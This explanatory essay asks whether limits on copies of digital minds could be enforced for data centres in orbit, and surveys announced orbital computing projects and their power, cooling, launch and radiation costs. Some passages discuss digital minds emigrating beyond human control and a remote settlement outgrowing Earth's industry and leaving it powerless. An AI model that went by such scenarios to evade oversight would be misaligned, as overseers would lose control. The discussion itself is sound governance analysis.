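# Computing in space and limits on the number of digital minds

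## Why might copies of digital minds be limited, and would the reasons hold off Earth?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. It could be an emulation, meaning a simulation of one person's brain detailed enough to behave as that person would, or an AI system with interests of its own. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes the first kind as a simulated person who reacts to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox as the original would. Nobody has built one, but if somebody did, the owner could copy it as easily as any other program, and governments might then want to limit how many copies run at once.

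An instance is one running copy of a digital mind, so a stored backup is not an instance. Digital minds might run faster or slower than brains. The speed-up factor is the number of seconds of experience a mind has for each second on the clock, and subjective time is clock time multiplied by that factor. A mind with a speed-up factor of 100 lives through a century in a year. A copy cap is a legal limit on how many instances may run. Lawmakers could count them by number, by subjective time or by computing power.

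A limit on copies of digital minds is easiest to enforce when the computers are on a state's own territory, where an inspector can enter the building and a court can order the local utility to cut the power. Several companies now plan to put large data centres in orbit, where neither is possible. Whether a limit could hold there depends on law, rockets, radio links and perhaps force, and on whether anyone would still have a reason to enforce it.

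No cap on copies of digital minds exists today. The philosopher Bradford Saad writes in *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* that state governance of digital minds does not yet exist. The closest thing to a cap is a group of American state laws that deny AI systems a status, but these laws don't limit how many systems can run. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that declare AI non-conscious, bar it from legal personhood or do something related. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts four states that have passed one: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

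Philosophers also dispute whether software can be a mind. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman hold that the right computation would be conscious on any hardware, and they list John Searle among the philosophers whose views they reject. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey by Lucius Caviola and Saad, 51 experts forecast what share of citizens would believe that digital minds exist ten years after the first one appeared. The median forecast was 60%. Even after digital minds exist, a legislature debating a cap on copies could therefore face a large minority of citizens who don't believe they do.

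Consciousness may not be the only basis for a political claim, though. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's account of a citizen as someone with a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. They argue that an AI system could have both without feeling anything, but they don't think any current system has both.

### The case for a limit

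The standard argument for limiting the number of digital minds, assuming they exist and matter, comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). It starts with how fast they could be copied. A human population takes decades to double, and a child takes many years to become useful, whereas a copied mind is an adult immediately. Hardware is the only bottleneck, and investors will keep building it for as long as the minds on it earn more than it costs. A thousand minds whose number doubled every month would outnumber humanity in under two years.

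Copying digital workers could also drive down wages. Suppose a digital accountant costs two dollars an hour in chips and electricity. Anyone who can sell an hour of accounting for more than that gains by starting another copy, and each new copy lowers the price until it reaches about two dollars. That wage can't support a human accountant, or an older digital one that needs twice the hardware for the same work. Shulman and Bostrom call this result machine subsistence. It could leave humans dependent on public support just as the number of claimants was growing rapidly.

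Suppose a country of ten million people pays everyone a basic income of $10,000 a year, at a total cost of $100 billion. If 990 million digital minds acquire an equal claim on the same fund, the payment falls to $100. That may be plenty for a digital mind, but a human would starve on it. Allocating the money by how much good it does would leave humans with even less, because the sum that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. If each digital mind also had a vote, humans would hold only 1% of the votes. Digital minds would decide taxes, payments and property law, and whoever could afford the most copies might decide the election.

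It is unclear how fast any of this would happen. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts the number of digital minds, which he calls still largely hypothetical and defines by outward traits such as stable goals and personality. He estimates hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. In most of his scenarios, demand runs out before computing power does, because people want only so many virtual friends, secretaries and game characters. This counts against the view that only hardware would limit growth. But limited demand is only partly reassuring, since hundreds of millions is already the population of a large country, and Shiller's highest numbers come from uses, such as replacing office workers, that human sociability does not limit.

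Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to consider whether it would be fair to restrict the reproduction of digital minds but not of humans. Suppose people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Some people would make enormous numbers of children they could not support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Human societies would surely restrict the practice. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs before creating it, or the state might issue reproductive permits by quota. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with reactors, similar rules may be acceptable for minds that can copy themselves, since the rules would be based on the ability to multiply at will and not on what a mind is made of.

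Of the two remedies, only the quota caps the number of copies. A company rich enough to pay the bond for a billion copies could still make them. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest making anyone who duplicates themselves share a single vote with the duplicates. This would remove the incentive to make copies for their votes without limiting how many anyone could make, so the threat to elections is a weaker argument for a cap than it first appears.

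The analogy also wouldn't by itself justify a cap that allowed a digital mind no copies at all, since a society with reactors would presumably still let people have some children. Shulman and Bostrom admit that restricting human reproduction would infringe a liberty that most people take seriously. They also warn that privileges for one's own kind have an ugly history, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

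In their later list of propositions, Bostrom and Shulman say that freedom of reproduction would need adapting for minds with superhuman reproductive powers, much as campaign finance law restricts the speech of billionaires. They repeat their points about votes and the safety net, and add that somebody has to make sure the new minds have adequately good lives. Most human parents love their children, but a company that starts ten thousand instances to clear a backlog may feel nothing for them. Bostrom and Shulman offer all of this tentatively, and when they wrote, they thought it was too early to call for government regulation.

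Saad argues that if digital minds deserve legal protection, a state can protect only so many of them, and they may be easier to copy than to protect. In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* he favours what is in effect a cap of zero for now, because he thinks people currently know too little about the interests of such minds, and care too little, to be trusted with creating them. He would lift the ban when conditions improved, but has not settled on which conditions to require. His candidates include reliable ways to monitor a mind's welfare, agreement among experts about which systems are minds, and institutions able to protect those minds.

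### What a cap would count

Software is harder to count than people. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe an AI agent that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, which could be counted as one agent or eighteen. Counting the machines it runs on doesn't help, because a single conversation with a language model can move between chips on different continents. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the philosopher David Chalmers's candidates for the individual in such a system, including the model itself, a copy running on particular hardware, a virtual copy that need not stay on one machine, and a "thread", which is a series of virtual copies that handle the same conversation in turn. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred different virtual friends, which a regulator could count as one individual or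 a hundred.

Even when everyone agrees on how many minds there are, a cap on their number can give a different result from a cap on subjective time or computing power. Suppose one unit of computing power runs one humanlike mind at ordinary human speed. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well above human speed, so this example assumes that the hardware needed rises in proportion to speed. Of three invented companies, Company A runs a thousand ordinary minds, Company B runs ten very fast ones, and Company C runs a hundred large minds at normal speed, each of which needs 200 units.

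| Company | Instances | Speed-up factor | Subjective years per calendar year | Units of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 100 | 20,000 |

A cap of 500 minds stops only company A, a cap of 5,000 subjective years stops only company B, and a cap of 15,000 units of computing stops only company C.

The right unit for a cap depends on its purpose. A cap meant to protect elections should count minds. One meant to limit suffering should probably count subjective time, since Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, and that a mind running for an hour at double speed has two hours of experience. Subjective time may still undercount the experience of company C's large minds, which might feel more in an hour than small ones do, but nobody knows how welfare grows with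 the size of a mind.

Computing power does not closely match any of the moral reasons for limiting copies, but it is by far the easiest thing to measure. Chips are physical objects that draw electricity and give off heat, and as Arbel and colleagues point out, an AI cannot run without computing power. But a fixed cap on computing would allow more minds every year, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. The cap would also restrict weather forecasting and film rendering unless the regulator could tell which chips were running minds.

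### The same reasons at a distance

Moving digital minds into orbit would by itself change almost none of the reasons for limiting copies. If a company in Texas runs minds on a computer a few hundred kilometres up and sells their work to customers in Europe, those minds compete for the same jobs as minds in a warehouse outside Dallas. If the law gives them votes or a basic income, they can claim these from orbit just as a citizen living abroad might. If a government capped copies on the ground but not in orbit, the cap would mostly affect where companies put their computers.

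Some reasons for limiting copies weaken when a population supports itself and has little to do with Earth. Rawls thought that questions of justice arise when people share a territory, have roughly similar powers, can block one another's plans, and face a moderate scarcity that makes cooperation worthwhile. He called these conditions the circumstances of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that artificial persons would meet them even on Earth, since such persons could copy themselves, last indefinitely and live on electricity. A settlement of digital minds on an asteroid, with its own mines and solar panels, would meet still fewer. It would have no obvious claim to European pensions or a vote in European elections. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the possibility that humans and artificial persons might live as two separate peoples, related somewhat as nations are, and distance would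 make that arrangement much more natural.

The arguments from votes and welfare payments weaken as ties to Earth weaken, and the argument from wages weakens as trade with Earth falls. A settlement that sold nothing to Earth would not lower wages here, however many copies it ran. One that sold designs or software by radio could undercut human workers from very far away, at least in work where the signal delay is acceptable.

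Concern about suffering still applies off Earth, because if two runs of a miserable mind are twice as bad as one, they are twice as bad anywhere. Bostrom and Shulman place the duty of care on whoever develops an AI or causes an instance of it to exist, and that duty still applies when the hardware is in space. Shulman and Bostrom also take seriously the principle that people owe more to members of their own community than to remote strangers, but that principle concerns how much help to give, and it hardly excuses someone who builds and launches a computer full of minds that will suffer. Saad's point about protection becomes stronger with distance, because a state can protect fewer minds in a place that its officials can't visit.

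Strictly, the concern about suffering supports only a limit on bad lives, and a cap on numbers would prevent good lives too. On many views of ethics, a distant settlement full of flourishing minds would be very good, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that those views would count a failure to create such minds as an enormous loss. The best argument for a cap is that an authority may be unable to tell how the minds in a remote computer are faring, and limiting their number would at least limit how much could go wrong.

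The population also might not stay in space. Minds can travel as data, so a settlement could send a billion people home by radio if someone on Earth had the hardware to receive them. An Earth government could refuse to run the arrivals or to give them votes. It would have more trouble with a settlement that had outgrown it, even one that supported itself and wanted nothing from Earth's voters or taxpayers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that most of the solar system's resources lie off Earth, and that a society with access to them could grow far larger than societies without it and leave them powerless in a conflict. A settlement that started with a thousandth of Earth's industry and doubled it every year would catch up in about ten years if Earth's industry did not grow. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that underlies space law, needs supplementing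 to reduce the risk of conflict over those resources.

### Should a digital mind be free to leave?

The opposing view is that a population that wants to leave should be allowed to, and to live by its own rules. Human rights law already recognises a right to leave any country, including one's own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people rights against interference, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. It also considers a right to exit certain conditions permanently, so that nobody could reload a saved copy that had objected to being reloaded. A right to emigrate goes further but serves the same purpose.

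The argument is strongest for minds that have no political say where they live. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), by Adam Bradley and Saad, imagines an AI called Emma whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Her makers don't let her vote, own property, sign contracts or develop political views, though she lives under human rules like everyone else. If a government denies Emma a vote because she could copy herself, and then forbids her to go somewhere her copies would trouble nobody, it is using the danger she poses to its institutions as a reason to keep her under them, which seems hard to defend.

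A right to leave Earth does not imply a right to make copies. Software moves by sending a copy and deleting the original. Bostrom and Shulman accept that such a transfer can count as survival, and that it need not be wrong if the mind consents. If the original keeps running, the mind has reproduced rather than left. A law could therefore let every digital mind leave while limiting how many copies each one makes on arrival, just as a country can let its citizens emigrate without approving of everything they do abroad. A founder who leaves Earth to escape its rules and then starts a million instances under their own rules is exercising a freedom, but is also ruling a million minds that never chose to go.

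In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky worries that the rules of such a place could become permanent. Its inhabitants need not age or die, whoever controls the server could program it to undo any change of government, and anyone willing to intervene might be light-years away. He wants basic rights for digital people in place before they spread out. This would constrain the departing minds, but much less than a ban on leaving would.

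On balance, the case for capping the number of digital minds is narrower for a distant settlement than for Earth. It rests on protecting the minds in the settlement and guarding against a population that returns to Earth or grows larger than Earth's. A government that cited only its elections or pension fund would have a weak claim to interfere. All the original reasons still apply to a computer in low orbit that serves customers on the ground.

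Any attempt to apply a cap there would have to work through the things that such a computer cannot do without:

- hardware, above all advanced chips, which for now come from factories on Earth;
- a launch, from somebody's territory or with somebody's rocket;
- power, and a way to get rid of the heat it turns into;
- communication links, if the computer is to take work from Earth and send back results;
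- a state that answers for it under international law.

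## What computing is being put into space?

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites, whose main purpose is computing for users. Companies have announced plans for more than a million such satellites, but the few in orbit today are small and experimental. Only one of the large American plans has a licence.

The main attraction of computing in space is energy. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), solar panels in the right orbits receive stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on Earth, and orbital data centres currently avoid some of the permits that data centres on the ground need. Most of the companies want a dawn-dusk orbit, a near-polar path in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km above the ground) that follows the line between day and night. Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data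 Centers* that a satellite there always crosses the equator at about six in the morning or six in the evening, local time. It therefore gets almost constant sunlight.

### What has flown so far

Starcloud, an American startup, launched its first satellite in November 2025. Starcloud-1 carries one Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres on the ground install by the thousand. The company has used it to run Google's small language model Gemma and to train a tiny model on the works of Shakespeare. Starcloud-1 was still the company's only satellite in May 2026, when Shi and Christensen (2026) surveyed the field in *To ODC or not to ODC* for the Secure World Foundation, which works to keep space safe and usable. The consultancy Cutter describes a successor, Starcloud-2, which would carry a cluster of chips and permanent storage and which the company aims to launch in 2026.

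China has more computing satellites in orbit. In May 2025, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first twelve of a planned 2,800 satellites in their Three-Body constellation. They have run a version of Qwen, Alibaba's language model, in orbit. The American paper *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) treats the constellation as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy.

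In April 2026, the largest computing cluster in orbit belonged to Kepler Communications, according to Network World's *Space data-center news* (2026). Kepler is a Canadian company whose satellites mainly relay data for other spacecraft.

Lonestar, a company in Florida, has sent a small amount of hardware much farther. In early 2025, its data store travelled to the Moon on Athena, a lander from the company Intuitive Machines. Athena landed on its side and soon lost power. The data store had a capacity of eight terabytes, about the same as a desktop hard drive. It was a test of storage and had nowhere near the computing power needed to run a large AI model.

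### Licensed and announced

Shi and Christensen list nine companies or partnerships that have indicated how many satellites they want. Five are American and, as Smith notes, need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites' use of radio in the United States. Only SpaceX has received approval so far. The applications contain little technical detail, so most plans have no figure for power.

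| Status | Operator and project | Country | Satellites | Orbit | Power per satellite | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In orbit | ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, Three-Body | China | 12 | low Earth orbit | – | launched May 2025 |
| In orbit | Starcloud, Starcloud-1 | US | 1 | low Earth orbit | under 1 kW for its H100 chip | launched November 2025 |
| Licensed | SpaceX, Starmind | US | up to 1,000,000 | 500–1,002 km | 120 kW on average | approved 25 November 2026 |
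| Applied for | Starcloud | US | 88,000 | 600–850 km, dawn-dusk | – | filed early 2026 |
| Applied for | Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | US | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km, near-polar | – | filed March 2026 |
| Applied for | Cowboy Space, Stampede | US | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km, dawn-dusk | – | filed by May 2026 |
| Announced | ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, full Three-Body | China | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km | – | listed May 2026 |
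| Announced | Google and Planet, Suncatcher | US | 81 | about 650 km, dawn-dusk | – | announced November 2025 |
| Announced | Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology | China | 16 | 700–800 km, dawn-dusk | – | listed May 2026 |
| Announced | TakeMe2Space | India | 6 | low Earth orbit | – | listed May 2026 |
| Announced | Space Compass | Japan | 3 or more | geostationary, about 36,000 km | – | listed May 2026 |

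SpaceX accounts for about 86% of the planned satellites. Google's 81 satellites come from a reference design in a research paper, and its plans may differ. Google and Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from orbit, said they would start with two prototypes launching by early 2027.

Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, faces more obstacles than its filing suggests. It had never operated satellites of its own when Shi and Christensen wrote. TNW's *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* reports that in mid-2026 Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded during an engine test on the ground and wrecked the company's only launch pad. Starcloud raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion.

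### The Starmind licence

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 for permission to operate up to a million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX calling the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star. The FCC approved the full million in its order of 25 November (DA 26-1273), but only in six bands of altitude up to 1,002 km.

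The first satellite model, AI1, would be 20 metres tall and 70 metres across with its panels open. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists its computing power as 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. TechSpot compares each satellite to a rack of AI servers with solar panels, radiators and engines attached. Elon Musk has said that the first AI1 could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027 (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). On 1 December Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform it designed with SpaceX for these satellites and perhaps for other companies' satellites too (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

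The licence requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. Riley writes that missing any of these deadlines would void the licence. A satellite counts only once it is operating in its assigned orbit, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

This schedule starts very easy and becomes extremely hard. In its last two years, SpaceX would have to add 250,000 satellites a year, but only about 15,000 active satellites of every kind were in orbit in May 2026. Launches are the obvious problem. SpaceX claims about 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1, which puts a satellite at roughly two tons, so a Starship rocket carrying 100 tons could lift about fifty. *Starmind* (Canales 2026) counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. At fifty satellites each, they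 could carry about 7,000 a year, so the first 100,000 would take around fourteen years. Regulators could approve more launches, but Starship had reached orbit only twice when Canales wrote. He expects a pilot fleet at most. He discloses that he used to work for Viasat, which opposed the application.

SpaceX asked the FCC to exempt it from all deadlines and from posting a bond, which is money that a company forfeits if it doesn't build what it promised. The FCC set deadlines but didn't ask for a bond, because its new rules don't require one from a system like this.

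The other main condition concerns dead satellites. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two of six shells below 600 km. Before using the other four, SpaceX must apply to modify its licence and submit a final plan. SpaceX wanted the option of parking some old satellites in high orbits or sending them into orbit around the Sun, instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere within five years. The FCC put off that decision for lack of information. Canales notes that nearly all the satellites in SpaceX's layout would fly above 600 km, so most of the million can't be launched yet.

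SpaceX must also report twice a year on figures such as the number of satellites in orbit, the number that have re-entered and how often operators had to act to avoid a close approach. None of the conditions that Riley, Canales and GeekRadar describe concerns what the computers run. Such reports would show the FCC roughly how many racks were in orbit, but not whether they were running chatbots, weather models or, one day, digital minds.

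### Who objected, and what the FCC answered

Three organisations formally asked the FCC to deny the application. Two of them, Amazon and Viasat, sell or plan to sell satellite internet in competition with SpaceX's Starlink. Amazon called the proposal "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". SpaceX's own documents give this some support. In the papers for its stock market listing, which Shi and Christensen compare with its FCC filings, the company warned investors that the technologies were unproven and that orbital data centres might not be commercially viable. The FCC replied that commercial viability was not its concern and that its rules do not limit the size of a constellation.

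The third was the American Astronomical Society, which argued that the satellites would seriously harm observatories funded by American taxpayers. Large satellites in high orbits stay in sunlight longer after dusk, so they leave bright streaks across more of the night's photographs. Their computers would also give off heat that infrared telescopes could detect.

The Secure World Foundation filed comments that did not oppose orbital data centres outright, but worried that safety rules written for single satellites fail when a company launches very many. Shi and Christensen give three of these standards: a 99% success rate in disposing of old satellites, a 1-in-1,000 chance that a satellite collides with something, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that surviving debris injures or kills someone. If each of a million satellites only just met those standards, the expected totals would be 10,000 failed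 disposals, 1,000 collisions and 100 human casualties. The foundation also pointed to the exhaust from so many launches and the metal that the satellites would leave in the upper atmosphere when they burned up. It wanted the FCC to approve such constellations in stages and without waivers. The separate debris plan for the higher shells partly meets this request, although the FCC has already authorised the full number of satellites.

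The FCC answered that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, and it carried out no environmental review. The astronomers replied that no other licensing agency can consider these effects either. Shi and Christensen describe the same gap. The Office of Space Commerce, part of the US Commerce Department, has proposed a voluntary certificate for new kinds of space activities, but Congress has not given it or any other agency the power to regulate these activities.

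The gap also matters for a cap on copies of digital minds, because an agency that doesn't believe it has the authority to consider a satellite's brightness is unlikely to believe it can limit the number of minds on board. Congress would probably have to pass a law first.

### A swarm or a station

There are two ways to build a large computer in orbit. The four companies with FCC applications have all chosen a constellation of many separate satellites that exchange data by laser. A customer's request to Starmind would go up to a Starlink satellite, then by laser to a satellite with computers on it, and the response would come back the same way. Blue Origin would do something similar through TeraWave, its planned communications network.

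Each satellite holds only about one rack, so a larger job must be split across several satellites, with lasers carrying the data that thick bundles of cable carry in a building. This matters little for answering questions with a model that fits in one rack, but training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Laser links can carry more data over short distances, so Google's reference design for Suncatcher places its 81 satellites in a formation about two kilometres across, with neighbours only 100 to 200 metres apart. Satellites that close together have to hold their positions very precisely.

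The other design is a single station that robots or astronauts would assemble from parts. Cables could join all of its chips, as on the ground. In 2024 Starcloud sketched a five-gigawatt station whose solar and cooling panels would measure about four kilometres on each side. Cutter describes a similar plan, which the company calls a hypercluster and which depends on Starship or another very large rocket becoming available. Nobody has built anything close to that size in space, and one bad collision could disable it. Starcloud's FCC application is for 88,000 separate satellites, so the station now seems further off.

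A limit on copies would be easier to apply to a station than to a constellation, since there would be only one object to watch and switch off. In a constellation, an owner could move a digital mind from satellite to satellite. Disabling one satellite would stop only the instances running on it, and the owner could restart them elsewhere from stored files.

### What the computers are for

These projects are meant for commercial AI work, with some government and military uses, and none of the companies proposes its satellites as a refuge for digital minds. SpaceX says Starmind will provide AI computing "for Earth", and Blue Origin cites "insatiable" demand for AI services to justify its 51,600 satellites. Starcloud hopes to sell storage and computing that is independent of Earth, according to Cutter, but the aim is to protect customers from power cuts and other failures on the ground. A company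 that earns its money from customers on Earth has good reason to avoid conflict with governments there.

A rack that can run a large language model for paying customers could also run a digital mind, if software can be a mind and the program fits on the rack. The owner could switch its use by uploading new files.

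## How many minds could computers in space run, and at what cost?

A satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing could run about a hundred humanlike minds at ordinary speed, if one well-known estimate of the brain's computing rate is right. The true number could be one, ten thousand or zero, because nobody knows what a digital mind would need. The engineering limits on how much computing a satellite can carry are better understood. They are mainly the sunlight it can collect, the heat it can shed and the cost of launching it.

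### Power from the Sun

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre facing the sun. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit yields three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground.

The orbital operator also saves on batteries. To supply one kilowatt around the clock from sunlight alone, a data centre on the ground needs about 4.6 kilowatts of panels and enough batteries to last through several days of bad weather. Forethought puts the cost at about $20,300, of which batteries make up 69%. A ground operator who burns gas when the sun isn't shining can supply the same kilowatt for about $5,600.

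In orbit, the same steady kilowatt takes about 1.6 kilowatts of panels, mostly because cheap silicon cells lose around 8% of their output each year. An array like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites would cost about $1,200 for that much power and weigh 17.6 kilograms, so the total cost depends mostly on the launch price. Forethought puts today's price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram, at which the launch would cost about $26,000. At $250 per kilogram, the launch would cost $4,400, and the total would match the ground system with gas backup. At around $50 per kilogram, Forethought expects orbital solar power to be cheaper than any source now available on Earth.

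### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Data centres on the ground release it into the air, but a satellite has no air around it, so the heat has to leave as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power P that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the area, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates on a scale from 0 to 1, and is about 0.92 for white radiator paint. Because T is raised to the fourth power, doubling the temperature makes the surface radiate sixteen times as much.

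A flat panel radiates heat from both faces, but it also absorbs some sunlight and some heat from the Earth. Forethought calculates that a panel at 20 °C emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137, for a net loss of 633. At 40 °C the net loss is 866. A satellite that has to shed 100 kilowatts needs about 158 square metres of panel at 20 °C, which is a square less than 13 metres on a side, or 115 square metres at 40 °C. By Forethought's figures, the 20 °C panel would weigh about 570 kilograms with its coolant loops and pumps, and the 40 °C panel, which is also thinner, would weigh about 280. Radiators like those on the International Space Station, which engineers designed in the 1990s, would weigh nearly eight tons to shed the same amount of heat.

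Nobody has flown radiators as light as those Forethought assumes at the scale required. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes heavier ones and allows an extra 25% of power for pumps, radios and other equipment. His radiators weigh about 1.25 tons per 100 kilowatts of computing, which makes computing in space harder but not unworkable.

Some sceptics think cooling could rule out large orbital data centres. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, reports a calculation that one data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, or about 200,000 square metres. At Forethought's figure for radiators at 20 °C, that area would cool about 126 megawatts, which is the heat from 1,260 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. Building it as one station would be daunting, but in a constellation each satellite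 would carry only 158 square metres.

Hotter radiators could be smaller, but current chips automatically slow down at about 85 °C, and the coolant has to be cooler than the chips. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) instead proposes panels with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips in between, so that the radiator is as large as the solar array and can stay cool. Cool chips also waste less electricity. The paper estimates that a satellite 20 metres wide and 2.2 kilometres long could supply 16 megawatts of computing and weigh only 150 tons, light enough for one Starship. The estimate assumes custom versions of almost every part and extrapolates the chips' performance from a single published temperature.

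### What a gigawatt costs

Forethought's cost model, published in May 2026, compares six ways to provide one gigawatt of AI computing for five years. The computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in all six, so only the other costs differ.

| Scenario | Cost per gigawatt over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery storage | $42.5 billion |
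| Ground, own solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Computing in orbit would cost roughly the same as computing on the ground if launches cost $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of today's price. The two cheaper orbital scenarios also assume that engineers can make the equipment 17% and 54% lighter than its equivalent on the ground.

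Whether launch gets that cheap depends almost entirely on Starship. Forethought estimates that each one costs $90 million to build, which puts the launch price at about $475 per kilogram if it flies only once. The price falls to about $93 if both stages fly ten times, and to about $51 if they fly 25 times. Reuse can't bring it below about $13, the cost of propellant and ground operations. When Forethought wrote, SpaceX had reused a booster but never an upper stage. Forethought thinks orbital data centres could compete on cost within three to five years if development stays on track, though they probably won't be a meaningful share of computing before 2030. By then, chip supply may be a tighter limit than rocket supply.

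Turyshev is less optimistic. He leaves out the chips and calculates how much an operator can afford to spend on building and launching everything else. He estimates that a satellite weighs 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. The buildings, cooling and power supply it replaces on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, construction and launch together must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. At the public price, a Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram. Ground stations, operations and failures would lower the limit further.

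Forethought and Turyshev don't seem to disagree much about weight. In Forethought's slower forecast, 1,095 Starship launches put about four gigawatts into orbit, or about 41 kilograms per kilowatt at 150 tons per launch. The price of building a satellite matters more. Forethought's Starlink-like solar array costs only about $68 per kilogram. If SpaceX could build the whole satellite at that price, launching it at $100 per kilogram would meet even Turyshev's strictest limit. If the satellite cost more than $1,000 per kilogram to build, it would not meet his loosest limit even if launches were free.

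Some launch estimates are so low because they assume lighter satellites. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) uses Elon Musk's target of 100 kilowatts per ton. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt system would weigh 10,000 tons and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or 25 kilowatts per ton, it would weigh four times as much and cost $8 billion. SpaceX's figure for its AI1 satellite, about 70 kilowatts per ton, is closer to Musk's target, but the company hasn't flown one yet.

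### Failed chips and radiation

Nobody can repair the chips in orbit. Forethought cites a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips at Meta that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians on the ground can replace a broken part, but when a chip fails in orbit, the solar panels and radiators that served it go to waste too.

Forethought assumes that about 9% of chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience. After five years, 0.91⁵ of the chips, or 62%, would still work. The model therefore adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips, which an operator on the ground would also have to replace. The real failure rate in orbit could be lower, because there is no dust or humidity, or higher, because of radiation.

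Turyshev calculates that if 10% of satellites fail each year, the work they deliver over five years costs 27% more. If 20% fail, it costs 58% more. Chips in orbit also fall behind newer ones on Earth. If chips on Earth improve by 20% a year, the cost penalty at a 10% failure rate grows from 27% to 93%. That is serious for a company competing with data centres on the ground. It would matter less to somebody who only wanted to keep a particular population of minds running, although that population would shrink as satellites failed unless new ones were launched.

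Radiation wears chips out over the years and flips bits in their memory. Google fired protons at its Trillium AI chip and saw the first memory irregularities at a dose of 2 kilorads, but no permanent faults up to 15 kilorads. Behind a centimetre of aluminium at an altitude of 550 km, a chip would absorb about 0.75 kilorads in five years. At 800 km it would absorb 1 to 2 kilorads every year. Forethought expects that chips between 800 and 1,000 km would start to degrade within a year or two, even with shielding. This could be a problem for SpaceX's Starmind, whose licence covers orbits up to 1,002 km.

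Thicker shields would reduce the radiation dose. In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose hanging thousands of small computers on a cable several kilometres long, at an altitude of 1,600 km. Each computer would be surrounded by about two centimetres of aluminium and cooling water. They calculate that it would receive about 1 kilorad a year, and note that ordinary graphics chips survived 6 kilorads in NASA tests.

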